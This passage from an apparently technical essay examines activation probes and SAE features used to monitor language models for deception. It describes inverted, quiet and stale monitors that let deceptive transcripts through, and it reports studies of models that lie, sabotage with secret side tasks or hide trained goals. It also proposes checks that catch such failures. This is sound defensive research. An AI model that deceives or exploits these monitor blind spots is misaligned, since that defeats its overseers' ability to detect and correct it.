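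That result is in tension with the honesty reading, but the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Kaiser and Enderby didn't use the self-focusing prompt, and a classifier that works on ordinary facts may fail on questions about consciousness. Steering might also change what a model represents as true rather than reveal it. Kaiser and Enderby suggest combining the approaches, for example by running such a classifier while steering the features.

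A simpler test would be to keep the same prompt and steering but ask questions with known answers, such as whether the model has a body or ate breakfast this morning. If the features control the model's own deception, turning them down shouldn't make it claim to have eaten breakfast. If they control caution or a tendency to say "no", turning them down should make such false claims more common too. Without such a test, the experiment is good evidence that steering these features changes what the model says about itself under one prompt, but weak evidence about whether its claims are honest.

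### Four outcomes

The table shows what to conclude from each combination of reading and steering, assuming that the tests included the controls above.

| Outcome | What it supports | Use in detection | Use in control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and steers | The name describes both what activates the feature and what it does, in the contexts tested | Yes, in those contexts | Yes, at the strengths tested | The coffee feature in layer 18, though only on a few prompts and without random controls |
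| Reads only | The feature carries information about the property, but there is no evidence that it controls the behaviour | Yes | No | Vicentino's feature for what the model knows |
| Steers only | The name should describe the effect on outputs | No, unless it passes a separate test with labels | Yes, after checking for side effects | A feature that makes deceptive answers more common but is no more active during lies than honest answers (invented) |
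| Steers in reverse | The name doesn't predict the effect, which may depend on the input | Possibly, with the sign set by labels | No, until the reversal is understood | The deceptive replies that became honest when researchers turned "deception" up in Qwen3-4B |

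## Keeping a safety monitor from running inverted

A monitor with the wrong sign sends honest transcripts to the reviewers and lets the deceptive ones through. This can go unnoticed for a long time, because in many set-ups the monitor flags as many transcripts as it would with the correct sign.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 transcripts a day, of which 100 are deceptive, and reviewers have time to read 200. The monitor gives each transcript a deception score and sends the reviewers the 200 with the highest scores. If the score has the right sign, 90 of those 200 are deceptive. If the sign is reversed, the reviewers get the 200 that should have scored lowest, and almost none of them are deceptive. Reviewers without a monitor would find two on average by picking 200 at random, so the inverted monitor is worse than having none.

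The better the monitor, the more completely an inversion disables it. If the scores of honest and deceptive transcripts form two bell curves of equal width, catching 90 deceptive transcripts with 110 false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.994. Reversing the scores lowers the AUROC to about 0.006, and the expected number of deceptive transcripts among the 200 flagged is then effectively zero.

### Silent and loud inversion

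Whether anyone notices the inversion depends on how the monitor turns scores into flags. The table uses the same 10,000 transcripts. Its third row assumes that the monitor gave 9,700 honest transcripts a probability of deception below 0.1, which inversion turns into a probability above 0.9. The fourth row assumes that the scores of honest transcripts are spread evenly on both sides of zero.

| How the monitor sets flags | Right sign | Inverted |
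|---|---|---|
| The 200 highest scores | 200 flags, 90 deceptive | 200 flags, none deceptive |
| A cut-off reset each day to flag 2% of transcripts | 200 flags, 90 deceptive | 200 flags, none deceptive |
| A fixed cut-off of 0.9 on a probability | 200 flags, 90 deceptive | about 9,700 flags, almost none deceptive |
| A fixed cut-off on scores centred on zero | 200 flags, 90 deceptive | about 110 flags, none deceptive |

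With a quota or a daily reset, the inversion is hard to notice because the workload looks normal. With a fixed cut-off on a probability, it can produce a flood of flags, and reviewers facing 9,700 of them will look for a fault the same day. But it can also reduce the number of flags. In the last row the number falls by almost half, which a team might take for good news.

The one clue in the silent cases is that reviewers, who used to confirm 90 deceptive transcripts, now confirm none. But if the sign was wrong from the first day, they have no earlier figure to compare with, and an honest model would also leave them with none to confirm. If the sign flipped when the model was updated, the team may think the update made the model more honest.

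Teams have good reasons to reset cut-offs. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes that detect harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. That would mean about 1,500 false alarms a day instead of 100 in the example above. Resetting the cut-off on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without new labels.

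That repair is appropriate when the scores have shifted, but it would also hide an inversion that produces many flags. In the third row of the table, it would reduce 9,700 flags to about 100, all on honest transcripts, and the team would believe it had fixed the problem. This is an inference, since Shire and Kim didn't study inverted probes. It suggests that a team seeing too many flags should test the monitor on known deceptive cases before changing the cut-off.

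### Inverted, irrelevant or quiet

A monitor can have low recall, meaning that it catches a small share of deceptive transcripts, for reasons other than a wrong sign. The feature may be unrelated to deception, or it may be inactive on most deceptive transcripts. In the table, the quiet feature is active on 10 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts and zero on the rest, with ties broken at random.

| Monitor | Deceptive among the 200 highest | Deceptive among the 200 lowest | AUROC |
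|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Inverted | 0 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Unrelated to deception | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Quiet | about 12 | about 2 | 0.55 |

Flipping the sign fixes only the inverted monitor and makes the quiet one worse. A monitor that is right in one context and inverted in another can look like the unrelated one when the contexts are counted together, so these counts are worth making separately for each context.

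*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found inverted probes on a real model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The probes were trained on direct lies, in which a model makes up a falsehood. They were tested on cases where the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, although its other answers showed that it knew. Five types of probe had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 and caught at most 1% of these lies at the usual cut-off. The same probes caught 76% to 99% of the lies in a game about whether the speaker was human. Probes trained on the hazardous-knowledge cases reached AUROCs of 0.94 or more, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect these lies.

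Moustafa and colleagues conclude that direct lies and these denials have opposite representations. Their experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the probes track something that accompanies lying in one setting and honesty in the other, such as willingness to go along with a request.

### Deception features that stayed quiet

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of quiet features. It adapts a party game in which one player hides their role. The model is given an invented record of five rounds and the role of hidden leader of the Fascist side. Players then demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer will probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

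The researchers then looked at public SAE features for Gemma 2, which language models had named. The features named "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature named for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. A monitor built on the others would resemble the last row of the table, and flipping it would not help.

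In a version of the game about snails and slugs, the researchers also tuned more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B. Turning any single deception feature all the way down did not stop the model from lying, though turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features together did occasionally prevent a lie, but it badly damaged the text. Turning up a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions, and turning up the feature labeled "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't have.

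Another experiment had more success without relying on feature names. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts that tempted a Llama model to trade shares on inside information, and compared SAE activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two kinds of response formed visibly separate clusters. But in the dictionary with named features, those that differed most included "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These may only distinguish responses that place a trade from responses that don't, which is already clear from the text. The paper also doesn't report accuracy on new responses.

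The samples were small, at 2 to 30 games per model. DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary and warn that they may not apply to other SAEs. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the lies aren't evidence of spontaneous deception. The researchers also suggest that a feature for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing it breaks the model's play, in which case the steering may have worked in some of the incoherent runs.

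### Filtering data and setting rewards

An inverted flag wastes 200 reviews and misses 90 deceptive transcripts, but the team can score the transcripts again once it finds the error. When the score selects training data, the error also affects the next model. Suppose a developer keeps the 1,000 transcripts with the lowest deception scores as examples of honest behaviour. Almost none of them are deceptive if the sign is right, but if it is wrong, and the bell curves assumed earlier hold, the set includes about 99 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. Deceptive transcripts then make up about 10% of the set, compared with 1% of all transcripts.

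A reward does more damage still, because training makes the model produce more of whatever the score favours. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, study a method in which a lie detector helps to decide which of two answers, one truthful and one deceptive, a model should learn to prefer. A truthful answer gets a reward of 1. A lie gets 2 if the detector misses it, because it then fools a cheap evaluator, and −1 if the detector flags it. The lie becomes the preferred answer with probability

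$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

This is 12% for a flagged lie and 73% for a missed one.

A cheaper version of the method gives every flagged answer the negative reward, even if it is truthful. An inverted detector would flag the truthful answer and pass the lie, so the truthful answer would get −1, the lie would get 2, and the lie would be preferred 95% of the time. In the standard version, a trusted evaluator checks flagged answers and would give the truthful one its reward of 1, so the lie would still be preferred 73% of the time. These figures are inferences from the reward values, since the experiments didn't include an inverted detector.

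At least one team has reversed a reward by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a model to write text that people would rate highly. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the text natural, and the output stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

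The ratings in that case were correct, but the code that used them had an error. Testing a probe on its own would miss this kind of error, so known cases need to go through the whole system, all the way to the flag that a reviewer sees.

### What monitors could do in 2026

The strongest recent results come from probes trained with labels. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it should know to be false, usually because the same text contradicts it. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested the probes on AI agents with secret instructions to carry out a side task during ordinary work. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

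The gap was wider at a strict cut-off. At a false alarm rate of 1% on harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. The researchers set each cut-off using the harmless steps in the test data, which would not be available in advance for a monitor in use.

These probes compute their scores in a way that makes a sign error possible. After each step, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and read the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The score is the difference between the two readings. A saboteur would lie by answering "No" to this question, but by answering "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" Someone who changed the question without also reversing the order of subtraction would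 probably invert the monitor.

Some lies can't be recognised from the text, because two models may deny having the same hidden goal in the same words, one truthfully and one not. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested eight models trained to hide a goal. The probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.904 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths. A much simpler score, based on how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked, did about as well (a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe).

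One of the eight models secretly promoted a fictional company, but only to business customers. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to those customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it is serving free users.

Earlier detectors had done much worse on seven of these hidden goals. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Detectors that read activations or answer probabilities had a median of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but 0.50 to 0.65 on lies that models had learned to tell in training. Larger and more varied training data may account for much of the later improvement.

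Spontaneous lies, which no prompt asked for, remain hard to detect. The detector of Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues had overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models, but over 90% of the deceptive responses came from prompts that told the model to deceive. When the researchers compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt, the AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for these instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous ones. At its usual cut-off, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger.

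In the running example, a monitor with those rates would catch between two and nine of 100 deceptive transcripts, even if its sign were correct. The rates may make the monitor look weaker than it is, because many of the missed lies were subtle omissions or euphemisms, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

Reading SAE features instead of raw activations doesn't solve the problem either. Moustafa and colleagues compared the two on Gemma-2-27B with the same kind of probe and four kinds of lie. The average AUROC was about chance for both, at 0.50 for raw activations and 0.48 for SAE features, so the comparison can't show which input would be better for a working monitor.

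Laboratories have said little publicly about monitors of this kind. According to Shire and Kim, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says its findings informed the deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. Those probes look for misuse by users, not deception by the model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues describe the leading monitors for agents as systems that read text, and cite OpenAI's monitor, which reviews both actions and written reasoning. Neither account mentions a deployed monitor that depends on an unsupervised "deception" feature.

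### Before the monitor goes into use

The first check is to set the sign using labelled examples from contexts where the model should answer honestly and contexts where it has a reason to lie. Many of the probes that Jayabahu fitted only on the first kind of context were inverted on the second. On Mistral, training on direct lies also gave probes the wrong sign for denials of hazardous knowledge. If no single sign works in all the contexts, the team needs a new direction.

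The team should then freeze the direction, because refitting it for each new context can reverse a reading even when the model hasn't changed, as happened in Jayabahu's tests. A frozen direction may stop being valid, but changes in its results are easier to trace.

The next step is to record the sign and everything it depends on: the model version, the layer and token position, the dictionary and feature number if there is one, the follow-up question, and the code that sets the cut-off. The evidence for this step is mostly indirect. Retraining a dictionary gives its features new numbers and often new meanings. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) found in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* that how well SAE reconstructions preserve a model's predictions varies with the model and the layer, though they didn't study what individual features mean.

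Errors in the surrounding code can also go undetected for a long time. Cooney and colleagues repeated a well-known 2025 experiment in which a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. They found an error in the published code for setting the cut-off, and correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. The sign was correct, but a sign error could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

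One way to keep such a record usable is to store about 20 reference transcripts with their expected scores. Anyone who installs the monitor can then run it on the transcripts and compare the scores. A reversed sign, wrong layer or wrong dictionary would be obvious at once. This suggestion is based on ordinary software testing, not on a study of monitors.

### Known cases while the monitor runs

Once the monitor is in service, the team should regularly insert transcripts that it knows to be deceptive and check whether they reach the reviewers. If recall is 90%, the monitor misses a single case 10% of the time, and three independent cases in a row with probability

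$$0.1^3 = 0.001.$$

An inverted monitor would miss all three almost every time. Suppose the team had thought that there was a 1% chance of inversion, and that otherwise the monitor was working as intended. After three misses, that probability becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

If the team runs the test daily, a working monitor will fail it about once in 1,000 days. Even one catch makes a complete inversion very unlikely for that kind of transcript.

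Three cases are too few to find a partial failure. If recall falls from 90% to 50%, the monitor will still catch at least one of the three 87.5% of the time. A better test for partial failure uses 20 cases and raises an alarm if the monitor catches fewer than 15. This test detects the fall to 50% about 98% of the time, and raises a false alarm about 1% of the time when recall is still 90%. The cases need to differ from one another and cover each context in which the monitor will run.

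Shire and Kim provide the most direct evidence for using labelled cases. They simulated an attacker who controls a model update and uses it to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. The attack worked for one of three categories, in three of five runs, and neither of two checks that require no new labels detected it. Testing the probe on held-back labelled harmful prompts from all three categories exposed every successful attack. They devised this test after seeing the results, so it needs repeating on new attacks.

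### Reading the lowest scores

A few of the daily reviews should go to the transcripts with the lowest scores. In the running example, moving ten of the 200 reviews to these transcripts would mean catching about one fewer deceptive transcript every two days. If the monitor were inverted, nearly all ten would be deceptive.

The check also works for weaker inversions. At an AUROC of 0.14, typical of the inverted probes on Mistral, about four of the ten lowest-scoring transcripts would be deceptive, compared with 0.1 on average in a random ten. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, and the case for the check rests on such calculations rather than on a trial in deployment.

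An ordinary SAE feature scores zero on most transcripts, so the lower end of its range isn't useful. It makes more sense to track the share of transcripts on which the feature is active. A drop in that share among known deceptive transcripts suggests that the feature no longer responds to them, and a jump among harmless transcripts suggests that it now responds to something else.

### After every model update

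All of these checks need repeating when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two models and tested the frozen probes after common kinds of model update. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, it fell that much in only 1% to 3% of the tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast. On one model, standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after fine-tuning.

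The risk also depends on what the probe detects. In Duan's tests, 57% of the results for probes of private information showed large drops, compared with only 8% for probes that distinguished safe requests from similar-looking unsafe ones. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information had moved to another direction rather than disappeared.

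Duan recommends mapping the new model's activations back onto the old ones. This requires no labels, and it repaired every case that needed it as measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the monitor's cut-off. But when Shire and Kim tried two such mappings, one of them left the false alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. A team that uses this repair therefore has to reset the cut-off afterwards.

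Neither repair shows whether the sign is correct. Harmless transcripts alone can't show whether deceptive ones score above or below them, so the known deceptive cases have to go through the system again after the repair. This applies even when the update seems minor, because Laubrock found that fine-tuning reversed the sign of probes on negated statements.

### Planted cases and real ones

The main objection to planted cases is that real deception may not resemble them. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that there are no examples yet of highly capable misaligned models, which matter most, so every test involves some extrapolation. Going by the results on spontaneous lies, a monitor might catch 90% of planted lies but only 2% of those a model tells unprompted.

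More realistic examples should help. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception had near-ceiling accuracy on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception. If this holds for other models, it is worth collecting confirmed lies from a model's ordinary use to train and test the probe.

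The objection that the test lies are artificial casts more doubt on a passed test than on a failed one. A sign error in the code affects every transcript, so even an artificial lie will reveal it if the monitor used to catch that lie reliably. Missing three such lies in a row is strong evidence of a fault. Catching them is little evidence that the monitor will catch subtler lies, or that it will work in contexts where the axis itself reverses.

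Reviewing transcripts at random doesn't depend on what the planted cases look like. If the monitor in the example is inverted, all 100 deceptive transcripts are among the 9,800 it didn't flag, and make up about 1% of them. Reading ten unflagged transcripts at random each day gives a 95% chance of finding at least one deceptive transcript within 30 days. This is slow, and it works only for lies a reviewer can recognise.

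A false denial of a hidden goal can look exactly like a true one, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone. The available test is to train a copy of the model to have a known hidden goal, as researchers did for the eight models above, and check whether the monitor detects the copy's false denials. Nobody yet knows how closely such copies resemble a model that acquired a goal without anyone intending it.
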